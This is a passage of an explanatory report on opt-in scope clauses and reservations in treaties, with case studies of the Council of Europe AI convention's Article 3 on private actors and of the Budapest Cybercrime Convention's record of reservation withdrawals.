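# Opt-in scope clauses in technology treaties and their track record

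## How treaties let countries choose what binds them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. By default, a country that joins takes on every obligation in the text, but some treaties let each country choose part of what binds it. An opt-in scope clause binds a party to an obligation, or covers a class of actors, only if the party says so. An opt-out clause binds each party unless it declares otherwise.

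Negotiators use opt-in clauses when some countries want an obligation that would keep others out of the treaty altogether. These clauses, or similar ones, appear in treaties on cybercrime, conventional weapons, nuclear inspection and the ozone layer, and in the rules on the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A recent example is the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, which lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. The older treaties have decades of records, so researchers can check whether countries accepted more obligations after joining, accepted fewer or kept the same ones.

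### From signature to entry into force

Most of the rules that let countries choose what binds them come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). These rules are based on consent. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to them.

A government normally consents to a treaty in two steps. It signs the treaty and later ratifies it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory has one modest duty: it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Ratification commits the country to the treaty. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), there is generally no deadline for ratifying.

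After parliament votes, the government still has to complete ratification by delivering a signed document to the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records and notifies the other countries of changes. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 550 treaties. A country that never signed the treaty can usually accede instead, which takes one step and has the same legal effect as ratification.

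A country becomes a party to a treaty when it has consented to it and the treaty is in force for that country. Each treaty sets its own conditions for entering into force. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60 ratifications or accessions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by every state listed in one of its annexes, which in effect gives each of those states a veto.

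Amendments also depend on consent. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A country that joins after the amendment has entered into force becomes a party to the amended text unless it expresses a different intention. Parties to the same treaty can therefore be bound by different versions of it.

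### Partial consent and reservations

Under Article 17 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can consent to be bound by part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. If a treaty offers a choice between differing provisions, the country must make clear which it accepts. The United Nations International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafted the convention, explained in 1966 that the established rule was that countries ratify a treaty as a whole. Optional clauses are exceptions to this rule that negotiators have to write into the treaty.

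States can also limit what binds them through reservations, which are governed by Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A reservation is a statement, whatever it is called, by which a state joining a treaty excludes or changes the legal effect of some provision for itself. Article 19 allows a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, permits only specified reservations that don't include it, or has an object and purpose incompatible with it. If the treaty expressly authorises a reservation, the other parties normally don't have to accept it for it to take effect. In most other cases, a state that doesn't object within twelve months is treated as having accepted it. If a state does object in time, the treaty usually still applies between it and the reserving state, except for the disputed provisions to the extent of the reservation.

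Reservations also work in both directions. Suppose country A joins an extradition treaty but reserves the right not to hand over its own citizens. Under Article 21, country B may then refuse to hand over its citizens to A. The treaty still applies in full between B and a third member, C.

Countries use this freedom much more often in some subjects than in others. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos drew a random sample of agreements registered with the UN. At entry into force, 32 per cent of the human rights agreements had reservations attached, compared with 1 per cent of the economic agreements.

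After joining a treaty, a state can withdraw a reservation much more easily than it can add one. Under Article 22, it may withdraw a reservation at any time without anyone's consent, and the jurist Alain Pellet notes in a commentary that this rule ended a long controversy. The International Law Commission's guidelines, available as the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011), rule out adding a reservation after joining unless the treaty provides for it or no other contracting state opposes it. In practice, the Secretary-General gives the other states twelve months to object, and treats the widening of an existing reservation the same way.

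A party can accept more obligations by sending a letter, but it may need every other contracting state to acquiesce to a new exemption. If reservations disappear over the years and few new ones are added, this difference in procedure may be part of the reason.

Countries reduce their treaty obligations mainly by withdrawing. *Flexibility in International Agreements* (Helfer, 2013) cites a study of 142 treaties, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. The most common type of clause requires six or twelve months' notice, and the large majority do not require a country to give reasons. Some treaties also allow partial exit. A party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, for instance, can leave the covenant's first optional protocol on three months' notice, although the covenant itself has no withdrawal clause.

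### Five forms of choice

Treaty drafters have invented many ways of offering a choice. Five cover nearly everything that matters for the cases.

| Form | If the country stays silent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in declaration | The obligation does not apply | Under Article 41 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a party may declare that other parties can bring complaints against it |
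| Opt-out or reservation | The obligation applies | A state joining the 1973 convention on pollution from ships may decline any of Annexes III, IV and V |
| Optional protocol | The protocol does not apply | A separate protocol to the same covenant abolishes the death penalty for the states that join it |
| Menu with a minimum | The country cannot properly join | The 1961 European Social Charter requires at least five of seven core articles, and at least 10 articles or 45 numbered paragraphs in all |
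| Self-written pledge | Depends on the treaty | Parties to the protocol on children in armed conflict each declare their own minimum age for voluntary recruitment |

The boundaries are less clear in practice than in the table. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has refused ratifications with reservations since the 1920s, when it turned away Poland, India and Cuba. Yet many of its own conventions let a member exclude whole parts, and the ILO has always insisted that these exclusions are not reservations. Pellet, as the Commission's special rapporteur, examined this argument in a 2000 United Nations report and found it unconvincing, because a state that makes such an exclusion does exactly what a reserving state does. The Commission's 2011 guide follows Pellet's view that an opt-out is a reservation if a state makes it on joining, under a clause in the treaty, but it does not count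 opt-ins or choices from a menu as reservations.

A country can generally make an opt-in declaration at any time, but it normally has to opt out when it joins the treaty. Some treaties allow later exclusions. Under the ILO's 1952 convention on social security, for example, a member may drop individual parts ten years after the convention's entry into force. Pellet classed these later exclusions as partial denunciations, closer to leaving a treaty than to joining it on special terms.

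A few drafters have tried to write clauses that move members towards fuller obligations over time. The ILO's 1938 convention on wage statistics allowed a member to exclude certain parts, but the member then had to report every year on any progress towards applying them, and it could cancel the exclusion at any time. The ILO's 1949 convention on employment agencies let members choose between gradually abolishing for-profit agencies and regulating them. A member that chose regulation could later switch to abolition by sending a notice, but the clause did not provide for switching back. The International Monetary Fund similarly let members use transitional arrangements for currency restrictions, but required them to notify the Fund as soon as they were ready to accept the full obligations.

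### Obligations, actors and partners

All the examples in the table concern which obligations a country accepts. A country can also choose whom its obligations cover, which carries different risks.

A treaty can let countries choose which actors it covers or which obligations they accept. The ILO's 1963 convention on the guarding of machinery applies to all branches of economic activity unless the ratifying member specifies a narrower application. A member that left out agriculture would still accept all the convention's rules, but none would apply to its farms. Under the convention on pollution from ships, by contrast, a state that declines the sewage annex declines one set of duties for all its ships, which remain bound by the compulsory annexes. A choice over actors can therefore weaken a treaty faster than a choice over obligations if the activity that worries the negotiators happens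 mostly among the excluded actors. The option in the Council of Europe's AI convention concerns actors.

Some treaties also let countries choose their partners. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a member could in some circumstances refuse to apply the agreement to another member. The United Nations report distinguishes this technique from reservations because it changes which countries a treaty operates between without changing the treaty's contents.

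Several of the cases are not opt-in clauses in the strict sense. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is an opt-out system, with a closed list of permitted reservations. A state joining the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can choose among its protocols but must accept at least two. Ozone amendments bind only the countries that ratify them, and countries write their own climate pledges. These cases belong with the opt-in clauses because they also help show whether countries that can join a treaty without accepting all of it later accept the rest.

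### Two expectations about what happens next

There is a hopeful answer. A low entry price brings countries in, and once inside they come to accept more. Helfer compares flexible provisions to insurance policies. A government that does not know how costly an obligation will turn out to be is more willing to join if it can limit its exposure, and other things being equal more countries ratify as a result. After some years the government knows the cost. It may have changed its laws anyway, or watched its neighbours accept the obligation without much harm, and then the original reason for holding back has gone. (Starting with the willing is also the idea behind Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, though there the treaty's founders admit whole countries in sequence.)

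The more pessimistic expectation is that countries will keep only the obligations they first accepted. A government that declined an obligation may have understood the burden it would impose. It already has a seat at the meetings and the reputation that comes with membership, and accepting more would add burdens without improving either by much. Helfer warns that if flexibility is too easy to exploit, countries that would prefer to cooperate have less reason to put effort into a treaty their partners may shirk.

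The insurance argument, even if it is entirely right, explains only why countries join. It doesn't guarantee that they will later accept more obligations, and a government that values its insurance has a reason to keep it. For countries to go further, something else has to change after they join, such as better information, new domestic law or pressure from other parties. Whether that happens has to be checked against the treaties' track record.

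### Counting upgrades and downgrades

Five measures make the cases comparable:

- **Uptake at the start:** the share of eligible parties that had accepted the optional obligation when it first became available.
- **Uptake now:** the same share at the latest available date.
- **Upgrades:** later steps by which existing parties accepted more, for example by making a new declaration or withdrawing a reservation.
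- **Downgrades:** later steps by which parties accepted less, for example by revoking a declaration or withdrawing from a protocol.
- **Conduct:** whether countries changed what they do, as well as what they have on file.

Depositary records are the natural place to look for a ratchet, a pattern in which upgrades accumulate and downgrades are rare. The UN's records list participants, reservations, objections and amendments for more than 560 treaties, according to the Peace Palace Library's *United Nations Treaty Collection* page. Establishing how countries behave takes other evidence. A government may withdraw a reservation years after a change in its own law made the reservation pointless, and in that case the upgrade changes only the formal record. A country may also follow a rule it never formally accepted.

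Upgrades need to be counted separately because uptake can rise without them. An invented treaty with an optional duty to admit inspectors enters into force with 20 parties, 8 of which accept inspections. Over the next fifteen years, another 30 countries join, bringing the total to 50. The two cases below assume that no party revokes an acceptance and that the newcomers never change their first choice.

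| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Original 20 parties accepting at the start | 8 | 8 |
| Original parties accepting later | 0 | 6 |
| 30 newcomers accepting when they join | 24 | 18 |
| Total accepting now, out of 50 | 32 | 32 |

In both histories, uptake rises from 40 per cent (8 of 20) to 64 per cent (32 of 50), and the number of countries open to inspection quadruples. But only history B supports the idea that countries accept more after they join. Half of its 12 original holdouts have changed position, raising uptake among the original members to 70 per cent. In history A, none of the 12 original holdouts has changed position, and uptake among the original members is still 40 per cent. The whole rise comes from newcomers who accepted inspection when they joined.

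The error can also run the other way. Suppose 4 of the 12 holdouts later accept inspections, but only 5 of the 30 newcomers do. Overall uptake then falls from 8 of 20 (40 per cent) to 17 of 50 (34 per cent), even though a third of the original holdouts accepted inspections.

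## The Council of Europe AI convention and private companies

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries that works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, whose 27 members all belong to it. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty gives its parties general duties, such as ensuring adequate transparency about AI systems and giving people a way to complain when a system violates their rights. One of the hardest questions in the negotiations was whether those duties should extend to private companies. The negotiators settled on a clause that leaves part of that decision to each party.

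### What Article 3 requires

The opt-in clause is in Article 3 of the convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. A party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI to those actors or by taking "other appropriate measures".

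How the convention applies to a company can depend on its customer. The full convention applies if the company screens benefit claims for a ministry under contract, but if it sells the same software to a bank, the rules depend on the country's declaration. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary adopted alongside the treaty, places contractors and public procurement under the rules for government.

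Chapters II to VI contain most of the convention's substance. They include principles on human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Where a system can significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that relevant information about it is documented in enough detail for the people affected to contest a decision. Parties must also adopt measures to identify and reduce risks, including testing before a system's first use where appropriate, and assess whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

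A few duties fall outside these chapters and apply regardless of what a party declares. Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done about both public and private actors. It must also have an independent body to oversee compliance with the convention, including its duty to address private-sector risks.

Article 3 is therefore only partly an opt-in scope clause. The chapters cover private companies only if the party says so, but the duty to address risks covers them anyway. The treaty also has no default for silence. A party that ratifies without filing a declaration has simply failed to do something Article 3 requires. (Defaults can matter a good deal for uptake, as the history of the World Court's jurisdiction helps to show.)

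### Amending a declaration in either direction

Article 3's only sentence on changing a declaration reads, "Parties may, at any time and in the same manner, amend their declarations." It does not limit the direction of the change, so a party that applies the chapters to companies could downgrade to other measures by sending a new declaration to the Secretary General.

The rest of the treaty supports this reading. If a party withdraws a declaration about its territories, the withdrawal takes at least three months to take effect. The only permitted reservation is for federal states, which must make it when they sign or join. The drafters included a waiting period and a cut-off date in these provisions but put neither in Article 3.

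A party that downgrades must still address private-sector risks, and it may not use the clause to limit its existing international human rights obligations. The Secretary General notifies the other parties of the new declaration. They can discuss its effects in the Conference of the Parties but cannot block it.

Ordinary treaty reservations are easier to withdraw than to add, but under Article 3 of the AI convention, a party sends the same kind of letter whether it is expanding its commitments or reducing them. If many parties later expand their commitments and few reduce them, procedure can't explain the difference.

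The drafters favoured a move towards fuller obligations. The explanatory report says that the approaches of parties that do not apply the chapters to companies are expected "to develop over time" as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but it sets no timetable. The AI convention requires periodic reports on private actors but, unlike the 1938 convention on wage statistics, does not specifically require reports on progress towards fuller obligations. Changing Article 3 itself would be harder, because an amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it.

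### Activities outside the treaty

Three exclusions apply regardless of what a party declares about companies.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activities, so it can cover a private firm as well as an intelligence agency. Exempt activities must still comply with international law. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security.

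The convention does not cover national defence at all. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The third exclusion, for research and development, probably matters most to companies that build AI. The convention does not apply to research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company can therefore train and test a model before release without coming under the convention, even in a country that has applied every chapter to the private sector. The drafters intended that systems, once released, should in principle comply, including in how they were designed and developed.

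The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is less clear how it applies to a system that a company uses internally and never releases. Parties must still exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about significant risks that arise in research and in the private sector.

### How the negotiators arrived at the choice

The convention's early drafts did not let states choose whether to cover private companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published versions. The first draft, of June 2022, and a revision published in February 2023 covered AI activities by both public and private actors. They defined "AI providers" and "AI users", and gave "AI subjects" concrete rights, such as access to records and review by a human. The working draft of July 2023 dropped all three concepts and no longer directly regulated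 private actors.

The official papers do not show who wanted this. The drafting group met confidentially, and in April 2025 the secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were not public. Outsiders have to rely on leaks and interviews, but these agree on the main points.

Euractiv (2023) reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* that the United States had tried from the beginning to limit the treaty to public bodies, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. Around the start of June 2023, American negotiators presented an opt-in under which a party, on joining or at any later time, could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" to AI other than the government's own. The EU objected. Euractiv noted that the American design would have spared governments the embarrassment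 of publicly opting out.

American officials also had a practical reason. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, interviewed people familiar with the talks and found that the European Commission and the United States had dominated them. The US Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its negotiators did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy, and they considered rules on governments' own use of AI the most feasible basis for agreement. Industry groups pushed the same way. According to the SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*, three of them urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to support binding requirements for the private sector. (The headline has their position backwards.)

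The EU had less to lose from a weak text than its objections suggested, because its own AI Act was going to bind companies in Europe anyway. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred a treaty with wide participation to an ambitious one that few countries would join.

By early 2024 the talks had stalled. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. These countries wanted an opt-in, while the EU offered an opt-out. A plenary meeting failed to settle the dispute, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. The compromise came in March. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework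 convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which went to its Parliamentary Assembly that month, already had Article 3 in essentially its final form.

| Version | If a party files nothing | The least a party can accept for companies |
|---|---|---|
| US opt-in, 2023 | The treaty does not cover them | Nothing |
| EU opt-out, early 2024 | The provisions on companies apply | Nothing, after opting out |
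| Final Article 3 | The party has breached its duty to declare | A duty to address risks and impacts |

Article 3 of the final text sets a stricter minimum than either proposal because it does not let a party exclude companies entirely, which both proposals would have allowed.

Critics instead compared the final text with the early drafts. Groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now had warned throughout that without enforceable rights the treaty would amount to a declaration of principles. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The center had itself campaigned against leaving companies out.

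The Council of Europe defended the clause by arguing that differences between the world's legal systems made two ways of complying necessary. The Swiss government elaborated in May 2025, telling a member of parliament that the wording took account of how countries, particularly those outside Europe, protect fundamental rights, so that more of them could ratify. The reply appears in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*.

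The evidence for this defence is mixed. Of the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in the talks, five have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and none has ratified. The concession may well have secured some of those signatures, since several of the governments had threatened not to sign. But so far the clause, which was meant largely for countries outside Europe, has been more useful to European countries. Ukraine became the first country to choose "other appropriate measures", and the Swiss government told parliament that such legal particularities were relevant for Switzerland too.

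### Whether "other appropriate measures" means anything

A party that makes the lighter choice would still breach the treaty if it did nothing about private AI. Some critics treat this choice as an exemption, which is wrong if taken literally. The Swiss member of parliament assumed in the question that a minimal version of the convention binds only state actors, and Hoxtell writes of "exemptions of most private sector activities".

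Stoyanova argues that Article 3 puts a positive obligation on states, meaning a duty to act to protect people from harm by others. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to private conduct in a similar, indirect way. On this reading, a country that chooses other measures has more discretion over how to regulate companies but must still regulate them. Stoyanova also finds the difference between the two choices hard to define.

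The Council of Europe's explanatory report supports both parts of this argument. Addressing risks means more than acknowledging them, the drafters wrote, and requires a party to adopt or maintain measures. But the measures need not include new legislation, and they can be administrative or voluntary. The drafters were nearly as permissive about the rest of the convention, which parties may implement partly through guidance, industry agreements and other non-binding measures. The gap between the choices is narrow partly because the chapters themselves are loose. (The explanatory report is an aid to interpretation and does not bind the parties.)

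The lighter option is weak because it sets no measurable minimum. A government could point to its existing discrimination and consumer law, add a voluntary industry code, and say that it had complied. Another party might disagree, but disputes go to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose, and the Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations. Council of Europe members face some outside pressure because they have all ratified the European Convention on Human Rights and answer to its court. The clause is therefore weakest for Canada, Japan and the United States, whose objections produced it and which are not subject to that court.

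Switzerland may provide the first detailed example of how a government combines law and voluntary measures. It has decided to ratify but has not yet said which choice it will declare. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, the government is drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. It plans to consult on the law in spring 2027, a few months later than it first intended. It is also preparing guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments, and has already published model wording for companies' codes of conduct. The government has said that the rules will mainly affect public bodies and will cover private actors where fundamental rights are potentially at stake. Switzerland will be a good example for the critics if most of the duties on companies end up in the codes,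 and a counterexample if most end up in the law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that the Parliamentary Assembly has already taken the view that self-regulation by companies is not enough.

### Signatures, ratification and declarations

The convention had 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The signatories were the EU, the five non-European states, and 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Three signatories had filed declarations about private actors.

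| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice for private actors | Means named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | Apply Chapters II to VI | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | 15 May 2026 | Apply Chapters II to VI | AI Act and other EU law |

The drafters wanted declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency. The declarations by Norway and Ukraine do little more than repeat the treaty's wording for the option they chose, and Ukraine's identifies no measures.

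The other 18 signatories can still make a declaration when they ratify, as the EU did after signing without one, so none of them has refused yet. With only one party, it is too early to calculate a meaningful uptake figure, and the database shows no upgrades or downgrades. For now, the AI convention is a baseline for later comparison and provides almost no evidence about what countries do after joining.

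The treaty is not in force. Article 30 requires ratification by five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. Four more ratifications in December 2026 would bring the treaty into force on 1 April 2027.

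EU countries can't easily supply the missing ratifications. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the Council of the European Union concluded that the EU has exclusive competence over the convention, so only the EU should become a party. France and Germany have therefore not signed, and the three Council of Europe member states needed to ratify have to come from the 19 outside the EU. Fifteen of those 19 have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

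Some websites nevertheless report that the treaty has been in force since 2025. Werner (2024) wrote in an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* that the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed it.

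The four governments that pressed hardest for the choice had neither ratified the convention nor filed a declaration about companies by 23 October 2026. The United States and the United Kingdom signed it on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025. Even before the treaty was final, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* doubted that the US Senate would approve any major new human rights treaty. If that is right, the other negotiators weakened the provisions on companies for a country that was unlikely to become a party however Article 3 was worded. They may still have gained something, because Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom shared the American position and can ratify without the Senate's approval.

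### The EU's promise and the AI Act

The EU's declaration is the most detailed of the three, and it depends on a law the EU can change. The AI Act, a regulation adopted in June 2024, sets rules for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, with stricter requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. In the declaration, the EU commits to applying Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" this Act, and adds that other EU law may contribute. The Council of the European Union tightened this link in its decision, under which the EU implements the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

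Accepting the chapters therefore required very little of the EU, because the declaration restated in a treaty what the EU had already enacted for companies in Europe. Hoxtell found that EU officials had negotiated on the understanding that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

By the time the EU ratified, its institutions were already negotiating changes to the AI Act. The European Commission had proposed amendments in November 2025, but talks between the Parliament and the member states broke down at the end of April 2026, a week after the governments had approved the declaration. The negotiators had already agreed on a new timeline ahead of a 2026 compliance deadline, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. They could not agree on high-risk AI inside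 products such as medical devices, toys and connected cars. The Parliament wanted to exempt these systems from the Act's additional requirements and apply only the existing safety rules for each type of product (The Next Web, 2026). Meanwhile, the declaration's text had not changed since a July 2025 draft.

Delaying the Act does not breach the convention while the convention is not in force. But if the convention enters into force before the postponed rules apply, the EU will have promised to apply the chapters through provisions that companies do not yet have to follow. The EU would then have to rely on its other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

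An exemption for AI in regulated products would be harder to judge. The Council's decision lists product safety legislation among the laws that complement the AI Act, so the declaration would technically remain accurate. But the convention concerns human rights, while safety rules for toys or machinery mainly address physical harm. Stoyanova notes that scholars have questioned, even for the AI Act itself, whether methods developed for health and safety can deal with fundamental rights.

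The EU's legal obligation would survive either change, because it promised to apply Chapters II to VI and the AI Act is only its means of doing so. If amendments left the Act unable to fulfil that promise, other parties could raise this in the Conference of the Parties, but they might be outvoted. The EU is seeking 27 votes there, one for each member state, so with four other parties it would hold 27 of 31. The Conference still has to agree on the voting rules by consensus, so the other parties could refuse to give the EU those votes.

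Neither change would require the EU to amend its declaration, and the Council of Europe's records would still list the EU as applying the chapters in full. A researcher would have to track changes to the AI Act to find out whether the EU had accepted less in practice.

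## The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and its closed list of reservations

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, more than twenty years before the organization's AI treaty. It commits each party to outlaw the same computer crimes, give its police similar powers to collect electronic evidence and help other parties' investigations. Like the AI treaty, it gives countries some choice, but on stricter terms. It is mainly an opt-out treaty, and a country that wants to exclude some obligations must say so when it joins and choose from a fixed list of reservations.

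The convention entered into force with five parties in July 2004, so there are 22 years of records on whether countries that joined with reservations later withdrew them.

### A common core and a closed list

Articles 2 to 10 require each party to criminalise nine kinds of conduct, from breaking into a computer to distributing child sexual abuse images. Later articles cover investigations. For example, police must be able to order the rapid preservation of data, and each party must run a 24-hour contact point for foreign requests.

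How far a party can adjust its obligations varies by article. Articles 5 and 8, on disrupting computer systems and on computer fraud, allow no adjustment. For several other offences, Article 40 lets a party declare that it requires an additional element. For example, a party may limit the offence of illegal access to cases where the intruder got past a security measure. Fourteen parties have narrowed the offence in this or a similar way.

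Reservations go further, because they let a party limit an obligation or leave it out. Article 42 lists nine provisions that allow them and ends, "No other reservation may be made." Some of the nine have limits of their own. A party may decline most of Article 6, on hacking tools, but it must still outlaw selling passwords for use in computer crimes. Under Article 14, a party may exempt certain closed private networks from surveillance, but only if its laws in 2001 already prevented it from monitoring them. (Sweden used this exemption when it ratified in 2021.)

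A country can make a reservation only when it signs or joins. After that, it can only move towards fuller obligations, whereas a party to the AI convention may change its choice in either direction. Article 43 requires a party to withdraw all or part of a reservation "as soon as circumstances so permit" by notifying the Secretary General, who may periodically ask about the prospects for withdrawal. Declarations under Article 40 carry no duty to withdraw, so a party can keep its narrower definition of a crime indefinitely.

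### Reservations on the record

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* reproduces every statement that parties have filed. When they joined, 38 parties made 96 reservations, with each party counted once per article.

| Article | What a party may decline or limit | Parties that reserved | Full withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Punishing damage to data that causes no serious harm | 5 | 1 |
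| 6 | Outlawing hacking tools | 14 | 0 |
| 9 | Some offences involving child sexual abuse images | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | Criminal penalties for copyright infringement | 4 | 0 |
| 11 | Punishing attempts | 4 | 0 |
| 14 | Real-time collection of data about communications | 16 | 0 |
| 22 | Jurisdiction over crimes abroad or on ships and aircraft | 13 | 1 |
| 29 | Preserving data when the act is not a crime at home | 22 | 1 |
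| 41 | Duties that conflict with a federal system | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **96** | **4** |

(A few entries are debatable. Georgia invoked Article 6 for a statement about adaptable devices that may widen the offence, and France limited part of Article 9 without using the word "reservation".)

The most common reservation concerns dual criminality, the rule that a country helps with a foreign investigation only if the act is a crime in both countries. Suppose country A is investigating an insult to its president and asks country B, where such insults are legal, to preserve an email account. Under Article 29, B must normally preserve the data for at least 60 days while A prepares a formal request to see it. With the reservation, B can refuse to preserve the data if it expects to reject the later request for lack of dual criminality. The reservation does not cover the convention's own offences,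 so B would still have to preserve data in a hacking case.

Some governments explained their reservations. Australia's federal parliament lacks full power to legislate on forgery and fraud because it shares that power with the states. Argentina objected that Article 6 punishes preparatory acts, which its legal tradition does not treat as crimes. The United Kingdom declined part of Article 9 because Scotland had no offence covering realistic images that do not derive from a photograph of a real person. A single statute could remove the British obstacle, but the Australian one is constitutional and may be permanent.

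Some parties have filed statements that go beyond the closed list. Costa Rica filed an "interpretation" under which it will not punish some non-commercial educational copying, and another under which it will not extradite its own citizens. Colombia cited Article 14 to apply its own privacy rules to the interception of content, although that article allows a reservation on interception only for certain closed private networks. No party objected to either country's statements. The only objection in the database is Armenia's, to Azerbaijan's statement about occupied territory.

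### Five withdrawals in 22 years

Four parties have withdrawn a reservation completely and one has withdrawn part of one.

| Party | Reservation made | Withdrawn | What the party accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2007 | December 2011 | Jurisdiction over offences its nationals commit abroad |
| Iceland | January 2007 | December 2012 | A wider definition of child sexual abuse images |
| Argentina | June 2018 | July 2018 | Punishing possession of such images without intent to distribute them |
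| Czech Republic | August 2013 | July 2019 | Preserving data without dual criminality |
| Slovakia | January 2008 | April 2021 | Punishing damage to data that causes no serious harm |

Argentina's withdrawal looks more like a correction than a change of policy, because its reservation described the legislation "in force until this date" and lasted 37 days. Excluding that withdrawal, governments have withdrawn reservations about once every five years. No government mentioned an enquiry from the Secretary General when it withdrew a reservation.

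Latvia and Slovakia each withdrew one reservation and kept another, on Article 29. Only Iceland and the Czech Republic have withdrawn all of theirs, so 36 of the 38 reserving parties still hold at least one. Hungary's reservation on Article 9 dates from 2003, before the convention was in force. The United States made six reservations in 2006 and has withdrawn none of them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime* (2005), which backed ratification, gave the same number.

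No party has left the convention or added a reservation after joining. Article 42 doesn't allow later reservations, so their absence is weak evidence of what governments wanted. Parties can leave with only three months' notice, though, so the absence of withdrawals is better evidence that they find membership tolerable.

Ukraine came closest to a downgrade. In 2015 it announced that it could not guarantee the convention's application in territory that Russia occupied. In April 2022 it extended the warning to all its obligations for the duration of the war, and in December 2023 it narrowed the warning to areas of fighting or occupation. The Netherlands, by contrast, expanded the convention's coverage in 2024 by extending it to the Caribbean island of Curaçao, without changing any reservation.

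### What Iceland excluded and later accepted

Iceland ratified the convention in January 2007 and accepted all its offences and investigative powers, with one reservation on the definition of child sexual abuse images in Article 9. The definition has three parts: images of a minor, images of a person who appears to be a minor, and realistic images representing a minor. Iceland accepted the first part and declined the other two. Under the convention, it therefore had to punish the distribution of images of real children, but did not have to act against images of an adult who looked fifteen or computer-generated images of children who did not exist.

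Iceland withdrew the whole reservation on 12 December 2012. Under Article 43, the withdrawal took effect on the day the Secretary General received it, and Iceland has been bound by the full text since.

Iceland gave no reason on either occasion. The most likely explanation is a change in its criminal law, since the reservation concerned the definition of a crime and the convention requires a party to withdraw a reservation once it can. But the government might also have been withdrawing a reservation that its law had made unnecessary years earlier, and the notifications would read the same in either case. Pressure from other parties seems less likely, because fourteen other parties have made reservations about images of people who appear to be minors, and all of them still stand.

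### More parties, and fewer reservations among the newest

The convention could grow through new countries joining, existing parties dropping reservations, or parties taking on new obligations through protocols. Most of its growth has come from new countries joining.

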